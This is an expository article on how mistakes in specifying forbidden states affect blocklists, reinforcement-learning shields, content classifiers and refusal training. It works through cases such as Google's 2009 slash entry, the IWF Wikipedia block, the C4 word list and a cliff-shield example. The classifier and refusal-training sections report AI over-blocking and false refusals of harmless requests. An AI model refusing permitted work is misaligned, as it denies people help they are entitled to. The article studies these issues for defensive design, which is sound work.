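# How errors in specifying forbidden states propagate through constraint-based safety mechanisms

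## What a forbidden set is and how it can be wrong

Many safety mechanisms keep a system from entering forbidden states, taking forbidden actions or producing forbidden outputs. For example, collision-avoidance software keeps a robot out of certain positions, and a chatbot's safeguards block certain requests. Someone has to specify what is forbidden and may do so incorrectly.

A note telling a babysitter which foods to avoid is a mechanism of the same kind. Suppose a child is allergic to peanuts, walnuts and sesame, but the parents' note forbids peanuts, walnuts and coconut. However carefully the babysitter reads and follows the note, they may still serve hummus, which contains sesame, and will withhold a coconut biscuit that the child could safely eat.

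Write X for everything that could come up: every food in the house, every position of a robot, every request to a chatbot. The *true unsafe set*, U, is the part of X that really is unacceptable, whether or not anyone has marked it. The *specified forbidden set*, F, is the part that the designers actually marked. The marking can then differ from the truth in two ways:

- *Omission* is U \ F, the things in U that F leaves out (sesame).
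- *Over-breadth* is F \ U, the harmless things that F includes (coconut).

*Mislabeling* produces both errors and doesn't add a third region. If someone swaps the labels on the peanut butter and the sunflower-seed spread, the dangerous jar looks permitted and the harmless one looks forbidden.

Nobody has U written down. If they did, they would use it as F. People learn about U piecemeal, from accidents, experts or a second round of labeling, and in some domains reasonable people disagree about where U ends. Over-breadth isn't always a mistake, because designers often make F a little larger than they think U is to leave room for error. For example, the dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) builds a margin into its measure of distance to an obstacle, so the robot reaches the edge of the forbidden region before it touches anything.

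### Four ways to write it down

The simplest way to write F is as a list. A list contains only the states somebody thought of, so its typical error is a missing entry. Entries can also become outdated when the states they describe are no longer dangerous.

A formula replaces the list with a test on the system's state. The navigation dissertation uses a function c(x) of the robot's state x. The state satisfies the constraint when c(x) ≥ 0 and counts as a failure when c(x) < 0. The formula covers infinitely many states, including ones nobody considered, but one wrong threshold moves the whole boundary. The formula can also have the wrong form. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed over a period exceeds a limit. A test on single states misses this violation unless the state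 includes a record of past speeds. The paper instead labels whole trajectories as safe or unsafe.

Engineers often use linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation with operators such as "always" and "eventually", to specify hazards that involve time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a water tank whose level should never fall below one liter. An LTL formula applies only to the first moment of a run unless an operator extends it, so "level ≥ 1" constrains only the start, while "always (level ≥ 1)" constrains every moment. If an engineer leaves out "always", F loses every case in which the tank runs low later. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) recounts that participants in an earlier study overlooked the "always" operator or added it by accident.

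That earlier study, *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), tested students over several rounds and also 29 researchers with prior exposure to LTL. Both groups made similar errors, and most errors occurred when translating an English sentence into a formula, which is what a designer does. The project began after two of its authors attended a robotics talk with a short LTL tutorial containing a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience spotted. Software doesn't protect against such mistakes, because it enforces whatever formula it receives.

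When designers can't state the boundary, they can label examples as forbidden or allowed and train a model to generalize from them. The typical mistake is mislabeling. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, on average, 3.4% of the labels in the test sets of ten popular datasets were wrong. Those were general-purpose datasets, and labels for harm may well be harder to get right. *RSafe* (2025) reports 74% agreement among the twelve annotators of Aegis, a content moderation dataset. That level of agreement limits how far one should trust any single label, though it can't be read as an error rate, since the annotators may have disagreed because the instructions were vague.

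Suppose that 100 of 10,000 example requests are dangerous and that annotators flip 3.4% of labels at random. They mark about 337 harmless requests as forbidden and three or four dangerous ones as harmless. Real errors are seldom this random. An annotator who thinks that every mention of poison is dangerous will mislabel every harmless request that mentions it, and a model trained on those labels will learn the pattern.

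The last way to specify a forbidden set is to write rules in ordinary language for people or a language model to apply. Such rules often name something easy to recognize, usually the topic, instead of the harm itself. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, distinguish the two. An educational question about chemistry, for example, has chemistry as its topic without asking for anything harmful. Written rules can also have gaps. Lyu and Rahmani translated eight rules for judging a chatbot's answers into logic and checked all 5,120 combinations of the attributes the rules could refer to. No rule applied to 476 of them, about 9%. In such cases their system gives no verdict, and the example drops out of the training data.

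### The mechanisms that use it

A *blocklist* stops any item that matches a stored entry. The list is F, and a correction takes effect as soon as someone edits the list.

A *shield*, or safety filter, checks the actions of a machine's controller. Alshiekh and colleagues compute theirs in advance from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. One version gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, and another replaces any unsafe action the controller chooses. A car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, so a shield has to keep it out of both the forbidden set and the states from which it can no longer avoid that set. Together, these states make up the *backward reachable tube*.

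A *content classifier* is a trained model that reads a request or an answer and estimates whether it belongs to F. Anthropic uses such classifiers on its language model Claude Fable 5. When one flags a request or an answer, the system passes the request to a less capable model (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

Other mechanisms use F while a system is still learning. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number called the *reward* after each step and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It learns a *policy*, a rule that picks an action, or assigns a probability to each action, in every state. *Constrained reinforcement learning* adds a second number, the *cost*, which marks forbidden states or actions, and training keeps the expected total cost below a budget.

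Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, set the cost to 1 when the system enters the unsafe set and to 0 otherwise, so the budget is the probability of failure they are willing to accept. They assume almost nothing about how the environment behaves or what it rewards, but they do assume that they know the unsafe set, which in the terms used here means F = U. Their safety guarantees are about F.

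*Refusal training* teaches a language model to decline forbidden requests on its own. One common method trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one labeled. Lyu and Rahmani point out that a label based on a misread request can push the model toward answering something harmful or refusing something harmless. Refusing a harmless request is called a *false refusal*, and it usually happens because the request resembles a forbidden one. *RSafe* describes test sets, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, that check for false refusals.

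A *training-data filter* removes documents on forbidden subjects before training, in the hope that the model never learns what they contain.

Mistakes in F are harder to correct when F was used in training, because editing the cost function or the refusal labels doesn't change a finished model until someone retrains it. Content classifiers are somewhere in between. To change what its biology classifier blocked, Anthropic rewrote the rules, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier, but it did not have to retrain Fable 5 itself.

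### Wrong rules and wrong detectors

For example, a filter might have the rule "block all biology questions" and a detector that recognizes biology questions perfectly. Of 1,000 questions, 300 are about biology. Five of the 1,000 are dangerous, four of them in biology and one in chemistry. The filter blocks all 300 biology questions and nothing else.

The filter has applied its rule correctly every time, but it has blocked 296 harmless questions (*false positives*) and let one dangerous question through (a *false negative*). Its *precision*, the share of blocked items that are harmful, is 4/300, or about 1.3%. Its *recall*, the share of harmful items that it blocks, is 4/5, or 80%. All 297 mistakes are *specification errors*, meaning that the rule draws the boundary in the wrong place. A *classifier error* would be the detector misapplying the rule, for example by mistaking a cooking question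 for a biology question.

Let U be the set of items that are actually dangerous, F the set that the rule forbids, and D the set that the filter blocks. False positives are D \ U and false negatives are U \ D. With a perfect detector, D equals F, so every false positive comes from over-breadth in the rule and every false negative from an omission. With an imperfect detector, errors in the rule mix with errors in detection and can cancel out, as when the detector accidentally blocks something dangerous that the rule omits. Better detectors bring D closer to F, but they don't bring F closer to U. The biology filter would therefore get a perfect score on a test that only compares the detector's decisions with the rule.

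The term "false positive" can imply a comparison with either F or U, and Anthropic uses it both ways in the same announcement. It first explains false positives as cases where the classifier fires on content outside its intended scope, which is a comparison with F. Later it also uses the term for very low-risk requests inside a safety margin, where it intends the classifier to fire, so the comparison there is with U.

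Fable 5's launch produced what look like examples of both errors. Silicon Canals reported that journalists set off the classifier by asking "What are mitochondria". The classifier was applying its rule correctly, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. Silicon Canals also reported that a researcher at an institute for disease modeling set off the classifier in Anthropic's coding tool when the researcher's only input was the word "Hello". This looks like a classifier error, but coding tools commonly send background text along with the user's words. If that text described a disease model, the classifier may have been applying its rule correctly here too. Telling the two errors apart therefore requires the full input as well as the rule.

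Lyu and Rahmani's system makes the separation easier because it stores each intermediate judgment. A language model first makes judgments such as whether a request asks for step-by-step instructions, and fixed rules then determine whether a refusal is justified. Of 182 prompts, the model labeled 43 as requests for steps when the most common answer among six human raters was that they were not, and it missed none that the raters' most common answer identified. These classifier errors are all false positives. Under the rules, refusing a request for steps on a sensitive topic counts as justified, so a false positive can cause training to reward a needless refusal. Lyu and Rahmani did not measure how often that happened.

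### What the default does to a forgotten entry

The note on the fridge is a *default-permit* system, because the child may eat anything it doesn't list. If the parents had instead listed the allowed foods and forbidden everything else, the system would be *default-deny*. F would then be X \ A, the complement of the permission list A.

The effect of forgetting an entry depends on whether the list names forbidden or allowed foods. Forgetting sesame on a list of forbidden foods lets a dangerous food through, while forgetting rice on a list of allowed foods means the child misses out on rice.

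In a 1975 paper on protecting stored information, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued that a system should specify what is permitted rather than what is forbidden. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* lists this rule, "fail-safe defaults", among the eight they proposed. They reasoned that the designers of any large system will fail to think some objects through, so it is safer if those objects are inaccessible by default. Mistakes are also easier to detect in a mechanism that grants permission, because they tend to deny access to someone who needs it, and people soon notice. A mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to allow access that nobody intended, which can go unnoticed because ordinary users don't test whether they can reach things that should be off limits.

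Some modern evidence suggests that omissions can survive even when people are looking for them. Siu and colleagues asked 62 people whether sets of formal rules would guarantee that a team won a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants chose from three answers and were right 45% of the time on average. They did well on rules that did guarantee a win. When an omission in the rules allowed a losing plan, participants were wrong more often than right, and about as confident as when they were right.

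The first half of the 1975 argument depends on two unstated conditions. Somebody has to want the blocked thing, and they have to be able to tell that it was blocked. Both held for Fable 5's biology filter, and its over-blocking became a running joke, according to The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* (2026). But Fortune (2026) described another restriction on the same model, under which users received deliberately weakened answers without notice. A user who got a weakened answer to a harmless question would have had little reason to suspect a filter.

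Default-deny can also fail silently. If someone wrongly adds a dangerous item to the permission list, that item is missing from the forbidden set, and no one will complain about it. The case for default-deny depends on people forgetting to list items more often than they list them wrongly. It also depends on refusal being safe, which isn't always true. A store's emergency exit keeps outsiders out but has to open for the people inside, and a car on a motorway can't safely refuse every action.

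Saltzer and Schroeder claim that complaints quickly reveal over-broad entries, while omissions stay hidden until an accident, an attack or a deliberate search exposes them. This claim is best treated as a hypothesis. An over-broad entry that stood for years without complaint would be evidence against it, as would an omission that ordinary users reported within days.

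## Three blocklists with wrong entries

Errors are easiest to follow in a blocklist because the mechanism involves no learning or motion, and an item either matches an entry or doesn't. But the number of wrong entries is a poor guide to the damage, because most entries are patterns that match many items. If L is the list as typed and M(e) is the set of items the software matches to entry e, then the specified forbidden set F is the union of M(e) over every e in L. A single character in L can make F enormous. The damage also depends on what the system does after it finds a match.

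The three lists below were default-permit, so they let through anything that matched no entry. Millions of people saw the effects of one error within an hour, but nobody measured another for about two years.

### A slash in Google's malware list

In 2009 Google kept a list of sites known to install malicious software. Its search engine marked them with the warning "This site may harm your computer" and sent anyone who clicked on one to a warning page instead of the site. On the morning of 31 January, someone at Google included the entry "/" in an update to the list. Search Engine Land's *Google Gets Fearful, Flags Entire Internet As Malware Briefly* quotes Google's explanation that "/" expands to all URLs. As a result, almost every search result in the world carried the warning.

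The explanation doesn't describe the matching rule. One plausible rule treats each entry as the start of an address, so that "example.com/games/" covers every page in that folder. Under that rule, a bare slash, which stands for the top folder of any site, would cover every page on every site. The list still flagged every harmful site it had flagged the day before. But if one search result in 1,000 was harmful, the warning's precision fell to 0.1%, and it no longer helped users tell harmful sites from safe ones.

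Because Google sends out its list updates gradually, the warnings began to appear between 6:27 and 6:40 a.m. Pacific time. The on-call team found the problem and restored the old file, and the warnings began to disappear between 7:10 and 7:25. Gaither, in *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’*, puts the duration at 55 minutes, measured from the first warnings to the last, while Martin (2009), in *Google confesses to human error*, gives Google's figure of about 40 minutes for any one user.

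The error also had effects beyond the search page. *Google Typo Causes Malware Warning Misfire* (Claburn, 2009) reports that the warning page referred users to StopBadware, a nonprofit that helped Google set its criteria for harmful sites, and that the surge of visitors knocked StopBadware's site offline. Google's email service used the same filtering system and sent legitimate messages to spam folders. Restoring the list didn't return those messages to inboxes, so Google had to build a separate repair, which it finished on Sunday. It still advised users to check spam that had arrived between 6 and 8 a.m. on Saturday.

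### A Wikipedia page on a British blocklist

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British body, lists web addresses that show child sexual abuse, and most British internet providers block them. On 4 December 2008 it received a report about the Wikipedia article on a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions, according to EDRi's *Wikipedia filtered by UK ISPs for cover album picture* (2008). The IWF judged the album cover to be a potentially illegal indecent image of a child. The next day it listed the addresses of the article and of a page about the image file.

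Light Blue Touchpaper's *Technical aspects of the censoring of Wikipedia* (2008), a post on a security research blog, gives the most detailed account of what followed. The providers filtered in two stages. Their equipment first sent all traffic for any server that hosted a listed page to a second system, often a proxy (a computer that fetches pages on the customer's behalf). The second system then blocked only the listed addresses. Two entries were therefore enough to send all of a provider's Wikipedia traffic through its proxies. The Register's *IWF pulls Wikipedia from child porn blacklist* (2008) named six providers that did this.

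Wikipedia uses internet addresses to identify people who edit without an account, and it bars addresses that vandals use. Once the proxies were in place, all these customers reached Wikipedia from only a handful of addresses. If 20,000 editors share an address and 20 of them are vandals, barring it stops 19,980 people who did nothing wrong. Wikipedia's administrators soon barred unregistered editing from the affected providers, which served an estimated 95% of British residential users, according to the *2008 IWF action* page of Wikipedia's administrators' noticeboard. Those users couldn't get round the bar by opening an account, because Wikipedia didn't accept new accounts from barred addresses. The Register reported that people who already had accounts could still edit.

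F contained two pages, and the filters blocked at most those two. The lost edits, which weren't in F, resulted from Wikipedia's own defense against vandalism. That defense depended on different people having different IP addresses, which was no longer true with the proxies. Nobody could have predicted the damage by comparing F with the true unsafe set U.

The same entries also failed to block what they were meant to block. The IWF had typed the article's address with a lowercase letter where Wikipedia uses a capital. Some providers' software ignored the difference and blocked the article, but at least two providers' software treated the addresses as different, so their customers could still read it. The same list therefore blocked different pages at different companies. The IWF had also listed the pages around the image it objected to, so its entries covered lawful encyclopedia text but not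 the image files, which had their own addresses.

Whether the picture belonged in U remained in dispute. The IWF removed the listing on 9 December but maintained that the image was "potentially in breach" of the law, according to IT Pro's *IWF does u-turn on Wikipedia 'porn' blacklist* (2008). It said it removed the listing because of how long the image had existed and how widely available it was, and that it regretted the consequences for Wikipedia and its users.

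### The word list behind C4

The stock-photo company Shutterstock wrote a list of offensive words to keep its search box and recommendations from suggesting them. In the accompanying note, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the company calls the choice of words subjective and says it was based on the question "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That question is reasonable for a search box, because a needless entry removes only one suggestion.

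The team that built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of English web text from April 2019, repurposed the list to filter web pages. They dropped every page that contained a listed word, even once. Language models trained on C4 include T5, which the same team built, and the Switch Transformer. The list contains "sex", so a single use of that word could remove a long article on health.

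Dodge, Sap and colleagues audited the corpus in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) by building it with and without the blocklist. The blocklist cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million, or by about 8%. It removed 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks), or 21%. The removed pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed.

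A rule that drops a page after a single match would produce such a gap by itself. If one word in 5,000 of harmless prose is on the list and words occur independently, a 400-word page has about an 8% chance of being dropped (1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^400), and a 1,400-word page has about a 24% chance. Some of the real gap may exist because pornographic pages stuffed with search keywords can also be long.

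Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the pages removed by the list into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the others consisted of hate speech, but others covered medicine, law, religion, gaming and infant care. This suggests that much of what the list removed was not what its users meant to block, though the 31% doesn't measure the list's precision, because clusters are mixed and the list targeted more than sex.

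The removals also fell unevenly on different groups. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model, trained on tweets and US census data, to assign each page to the variety of English it most resembled. It is a rough instrument for web pages, but the differences are large:

| Variety of English | Share of pages the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
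| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The blocklist made the shortage of African American English in C4 considerably worse, but it was not the main cause. African American English makes up 0.07% of the finished corpus, or about 255,000 pages. At a removal rate of 42%, there would have been about 440,000 such pages before the blocklist was applied, which is still only 0.11% of the larger corpus.

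For each identity term, the audit compared how often pages mentioning it were removed with how often that would happen by chance. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", had the strongest link to removal, well ahead of terms for race and ethnicity. In a hand check of 50 removed pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were non-offensive or non-sexual. Most pages in this small sample were therefore ones the list was meant to catch, but several of the others discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage.

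Besides blocking too much, the list missed some hateful text, because people can write it without using any listed word. The list also affected how T5 splits English into units. Its developers derived those units from the filtered text, where the word "sex" never appeared, so T5 splits it into "s" and "ex".

### How long the errors lasted and who noticed

Google's error lasted less than an hour and anyone who searched could see it, but its source wasn't obvious from outside. bit-tech's *Google's "human error" blacklists 'net* reports that Google first blamed data from StopBadware, which replied that Google generated its own list.

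The Wikipedia listing lasted four days. Editors identified the two blocked addresses in just over three hours. It helped that editing had broken for a large part of a country and that some editors remembered an American dispute over the same picture that May. Light Blue Touchpaper estimates that a listing would normally go unnoticed for days or weeks. Some providers showed a "page not found" message instead of the blocked page, which looks like an ordinary fault, and many of their help desks didn't know that the filter existed. Wikimedia's lawyer, Mike Godwin, later asked for an end to false error messages, according to ISPreview.

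Researchers found the errors in C4's blocklist by auditing the corpus two years after the crawl. The people who had written the removed pages had no way of knowing about the removals, and neither did people using a model trained on the remaining pages. Other researchers couldn't easily check because C4's creators had published scripts for rebuilding the corpus instead of the corpus itself, and running the scripts cost thousands of dollars.

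This counts against Saltzer and Schroeder's claim that over-blocking soon comes to light, at least as a general rule. Google's over-blocking was noticed quickly because the people affected were trying to reach something and could see what stopped them, but nobody was looking for the pages missing from C4.

The word list is also still in use, although its audit recommended against using blocklists on web text at all. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested the list on web pages from August 2024, dropping single sentences instead of whole pages. This removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. *From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026) still uses the list for a German language model, but drops a text only if more than 0.5% of its words are on the list, which means at least six matches in a 1,000-word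 article. This keeps the English entries and changes M(e), a sensible repair because the single-match rule caused so much of the damage.

### Checks that would have caught them

Google could have tested each new list on 1,000 well-known harmless sites before publishing it. The slash would have flagged all of them. After the incident, Google promised "more robust file checks", which may have meant a test like this.

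A staged rollout is the other obvious safeguard. Google already had one, but it moved too fast to help. The bad file reached everyone within 13 minutes, and the first users didn't get the old file back until 43 minutes after the first warnings appeared. Stages limit the damage only if the pause between them is longer than people need to notice a fault. If the first stage had covered 1% of users and lasted an hour, the other 99% would never have seen a warning.

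Testing the IWF's entries against harmless pages would probably have found nothing, because they matched so few pages. Finding the problem required testing the enforcement, for example by trying to edit an unrelated Wikipedia article through a provider's proxy. Requiring a person to review any entry on a very busy site would also have helped. BT, one of the largest providers, seems not to have applied the block until the Monday. Light Blue Touchpaper suggests that BT may have had such a rule, though its updates may just not have run at weekends. The IWF could have found the capital-letter mistake just by opening the address it had typed.

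Reading a few of the pages removed from C4 would have exposed the general problem. If even a fifth of the removed pages were harmless, a random sample of 20 had a 99% chance of including at least one harmless page. The dialect gap is harder to find this way because only about 0.6% of the removed pages were in African American English, so a random sample of 100 would usually contain one or none. Finding that gap requires separate removal rates for each group.

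Some recent projects check their lists in advance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a blocklist meant to remove stories and essays about hostile AI from training text. The developers tested it on 529 labeled documents, aiming to catch all 230 unwanted ones while removing less than 10% of the training data. That cap would have ruled out an entry like "/", but it would have allowed C4's list, which removed 8% of pages. Even a small percentage can amount to many documents. The developers of the language model Olmo 3 removed roughly 1% of their pool because of banned words in web addresses. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the starting pool at 252.6 billion documents, so that step removed about 2.5 billion.

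A better check is to look at what each entry matches. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026), an AI agent searched 26.5 million Slovak web documents for junk and wrote a rule for each kind it found. A native speaker then labeled samples of the matched documents without knowing which rule had matched which document. For six of the seven rules, between 53% and 100% of the labeled documents were defective. The remaining rule targeted a supposed network of machine-translated sites, but only 1 of its 14 labeled documents was defective, about the same rate as in a random sample. Those 14 labels were enough reason to hold back the rule, which would have removed 0.28% of the collection, or some 74,000 documents, most of them probably fine.

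## A shield built on the wrong hazard boundary

A blocklist only compares an item with its entries, while a shield also checks where an action could lead. An error in the forbidden set F therefore changes how the shield treats states some distance from the error. How far the effect spreads depends on how the machine moves.

In this example, a vehicle on a straight track has a position p, counted in cells from 0, and a speed v of 0, 1, 2 or 3. In each step it changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 and then moves forward by the new speed. The track ends in a cliff after cell 9, so the true unsafe set U contains every state (p, v) with p ≥ 10.

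### Computing the safe set

To compute a shield, Alshiekh and colleagues combine the safety formula, here "always p < 10", and the model of the environment into a game. The environment may do anything the model allows, the controller picks actions, and the controller loses as soon as play enters a forbidden state. The *winning region*, or safe set S, contains the states from which the controller can avoid losing forever. The standard way to compute it is by elimination:

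1. Start with S₀, all the states outside F.
2. Remove each state from which no action is sure to lead to a state that is still in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.

The vehicle's next state f(x, a) depends only on its current state x and the action a, so each round computes Sₖ₊₁ = {x in Sₖ : f(x, a) is in Sₖ for some a}. The states that remain at the end form S, and all states outside S form the backward reachable tube.

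For the vehicle, S₀ contains every state with p ≤ 9. The first round removes (9,2), (8,3) and (9,3), because even full braking carries the vehicle to cell 10 or beyond in one step. The state (7,3) remains after this round, since braking leads to (9,2), which is in S₀. The second round removes (7,3), because (9,2) was removed in the first. The third round removes nothing. The tube therefore consists of the cliff and these four states in front of it.

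A formula gives the same answer. Braking from speed v covers (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 0 = v(v−1)/2 cells, so a state is safe exactly when p + v(v−1)/2 ≤ 9.

The shield allows an action only if the next state is in S. At (4,3), holding the speed leads to (7,3), which is outside S, while braking leads to (6,2), which is inside. The shield therefore leaves "hold" off its list of safe actions, or replaces it with "brake".

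Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 liters. The valve lets in up to 2 liters per second and must stay open for at least three seconds, so their shield prevents it from opening when the level is above 93 liters. If the tank really held only 95 liters, the shield would still let the valve open at 93, and the tank could overflow.

### What the guarantee is about

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the machine never violates the formula under such a shield, provided the environment stays within the model. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation. Both guarantees are relative to F, so the first still holds when the machine drives into a hazard that F leaves out, and the second still holds when the shield blocks harmless actions because F includes something harmless.

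The proof also depends on the model of the environment. The shield has to work only in environments that fit the model, so as soon as the environment does something the model ruled out, the rest of the play counts as a win for the controller and the guarantee no longer applies.

Some errors in the model do no harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) studies machines that can't fully observe their own state. It shows that a shield whose only task is to avoid bad states stays valid if the model contains transitions that never happen, but a missing transition can invalidate it. The probabilities of the transitions don't matter as long as the shield has to rule out bad states completely. This tolerance doesn't extend to errors in the set of bad states, which the designers supply.

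### Moving the boundary

Suppose someone sets the boundary at 12 or 4 instead of 10. The table gives the furthest position each shield allows at each speed.

| Speed | Boundary at 10 (correct) | Boundary at 12 | Boundary at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

With the boundary at 12, the shield allows eight states that it should forbid. Five are already over the cliff. The other three, (7,3), (8,3) and (9,2), are on solid ground, but from there the vehicle will go over the cliff whatever it does.

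At (7,3) the shield forbids holding the speed, which would lead to (10,3), and forces the vehicle to brake. At (9,2) it forces the vehicle to brake again, but the vehicle still goes over the edge at (10,1). The log would contain two correct interventions and no violation of the formula. The last state in which braking would have prevented the accident was (4,3), where this shield allowed the vehicle to hold its speed.

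A vehicle that starts at (3,3) reaches cell 5 if it brakes and cell 6 if it holds its speed. With the boundary at 4, the formula forbids both cells, so the list of safe actions is empty even though both actions are actually safe. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes a start inside the winning region, so the engineers have to decide separately what the vehicle does when no action is left.

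A shield can avoid an empty list of allowed actions by judging actions relative to each other. The shield in *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) blocks an action if its chance of staying safe is less than a set fraction of the best chance available. At (3,3), every action has a chance of zero under the wrong formula, and zero is not less than a fraction of zero, so this rule would allow every action. That is right here only because the boundary was wrong. In a state where no action could keep a vehicle safe, the rule would still allow it to hold its speed as well as brake.

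### Larger and smaller forbidden sets

These two cases follow the general rule that a larger forbidden set never enlarges the safe set. Suppose F′ contains every state in F and possibly others. Then S₀′, the states outside F′, is a subset of S₀. If Sₖ′ is a subset of Sₖ, any action that leads into Sₖ′ also leads into Sₖ, so every state kept in the next round under F′ is also kept under F. The final safe set under F′ is therefore a subset of the final safe set under F.

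A shield is therefore safe if F covers all of U, though it may be too strict. On its own, including safe states in F can only make the shield more restrictive, and omitting unsafe states can only add states to S. The number added depends on where the error is.

Suppose the designers mark only the edge of the cliff as forbidden, assuming the vehicle can't get past it. This works if they mark cells 10, 11 and 12, because the vehicle moves at most three cells in a step and can't jump the strip. Omitting every cell from 13 onward then does no harm. If they mark only cells 10 and 11, the vehicle can jump the strip. At (9,2), braking leads to cell 10 and holding the speed leads to cell 11, both forbidden, while accelerating leads to cell 12, which isn't. If the controller tried to brake, the shield would override it and make the vehicle accelerate off the cliff. An omission can therefore make a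 shield worse than having none, because the shield can force the vehicle into the omitted states, which it treats as safe.

Forbidding too much can have equally uneven effects. For example, a robot might move one cell at a time, or wait, in a building where a single doorway cell joins a 40-cell corridor to a 20-cell room. Wrongly forbidding the doorway shrinks the safe set only from 61 cells to 60, because a robot already in the room can stay there safely forever. But a robot in the corridor can no longer reach the room, so it loses 21 of its 61 cells. If there were a second doorway, it would lose only the forbidden cell.

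Designers could detect this problem by including a task in the specification. Carr and colleagues use specifications that name states to reach as well as states to avoid. If the specification required the robot to reach a charger in the room, no strategy from the corridor would satisfy it, and the designers would learn of the blocked doorway before they built anything. The size of the safe set doesn't reveal the problem, and the robot always has a safe action because it can wait.

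Without such a task, people may not notice the error. Saltzer and Schroeder expected complaints to expose over-blocking, but a robot trained with a shield that lists only the actions it classifies as safe never tries the doorway, so there are no blocked attempts to investigate. Correcting the shield later may not help much. Carr and colleagues found that they could gradually switch a shield off after training and keep most of the behavior learned under it. They suggest this as a way to remove an overly strict shield, but a robot that never collected a reward in the room would have little reason to go there once the doorway opened.

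### How large a buffer has to be

Designers who suspect that a boundary is slightly off can add a buffer. Let g(x) be the margin at state x, meaning the distance to the nearest hazard, with negative values inside the hazard. If the dynamics are deterministic, a starting state and a sequence of actions determine the whole path x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. The worst moment on a path has the margin minₜ g(xₜ), and the best that the machine can achieve is

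V(x) = max over action sequences of minₜ g(xₜ).

A state is safe exactly when V(x) ≥ 0.

Suppose the designers use an estimate ĝ that is wrong by at most e at every state, and let V̂ be the value computed from ĝ. Each margin along a path then shifts by at most e, and so does the smallest margin on that path. Since this holds for every path, the value of the best path also shifts by at most e. This gives |V̂(x) − V(x)| ≤ e, so V̂(x) ≥ e guarantees V(x) ≥ 0. A shield that requires V̂ ≥ e instead of V̂ ≥ 0 is therefore safe again. If it starts in a state that meets this requirement, it can always keep meeting it, because the actions that achieve V̂(x) ≥ e also keep V̂ at or above e in every later state.

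For the vehicle, let g = 9 − p, the number of cells left before the last safe one, so that V = 9 − p − v(v−1)/2. Placing the boundary at 12 gives ĝ = 11 − p, which is too large by e = 2. Requiring V̂ ≥ 2 gives p + v(v−1)/2 ≤ 9, which is exactly the correct safe set. The buffer fully corrects the error because ĝ overstates the remaining distance by the same amount everywhere. If the designers had set the boundary at 8, the same buffer would have stopped the vehicle four cells too early. In general, a buffer of e can make the constraint up to 2e stricter than necessary.

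The bound is of little use when a whole hazard is missing. Suppose an empty car park has an unmapped hole in the middle, 50 meters from the nearest obstacle on the map. The estimated margin at the hole is 50 meters and the true margin is at most zero, so e is at least 50 meters. The bound still holds, but a 50-meter buffer would close the whole car park. The designers also wouldn't know they needed that buffer, because measuring the error around known obstacles might give an e of a few centimeters. A trustworthy e is even harder to find when a neural network has learned the margin from camera images.

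Even a small e can change the safe set abruptly, because the bound limits how much V changes, not how many states have a V that crosses zero. For example, an aircraft might fly up a canyon too narrow to turn around in, with 2 meters to spare at the tightest point. Every state on the way there has the same V of at most 2 meters, since every path passes through that point. If the map is wrong by 3 meters, V̂ can fall to −1 for the entire canyon, and several kilometers of airspace switch from safe to unsafe. An error in the other direction could mark a canyon as safe when the aircraft doesn't fit through it.

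### Uncertain probabilities

Much recent work on shields is about errors in the environment model. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider a machine whose actions have random outcomes with unknown probabilities. A designer can estimate these probabilities from samples, but a shield that relies on the estimates may be unsafe if they are slightly wrong. Their shield instead uses an interval for each probability and keeps the chance of violating the formula below a limit for every combination of values in the intervals.

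The shield keeps a risk budget. Suppose the machine has 5% left, and an action leads either to a state that requires a budget of 8% or to one that requires 2%. If both outcomes are equally likely, the action requires 5% on average, and the shield can allow it. If the first outcome could have a probability of up to 60%, the worst-case average is 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 2% = 5.6%, and the shield blocks the action.

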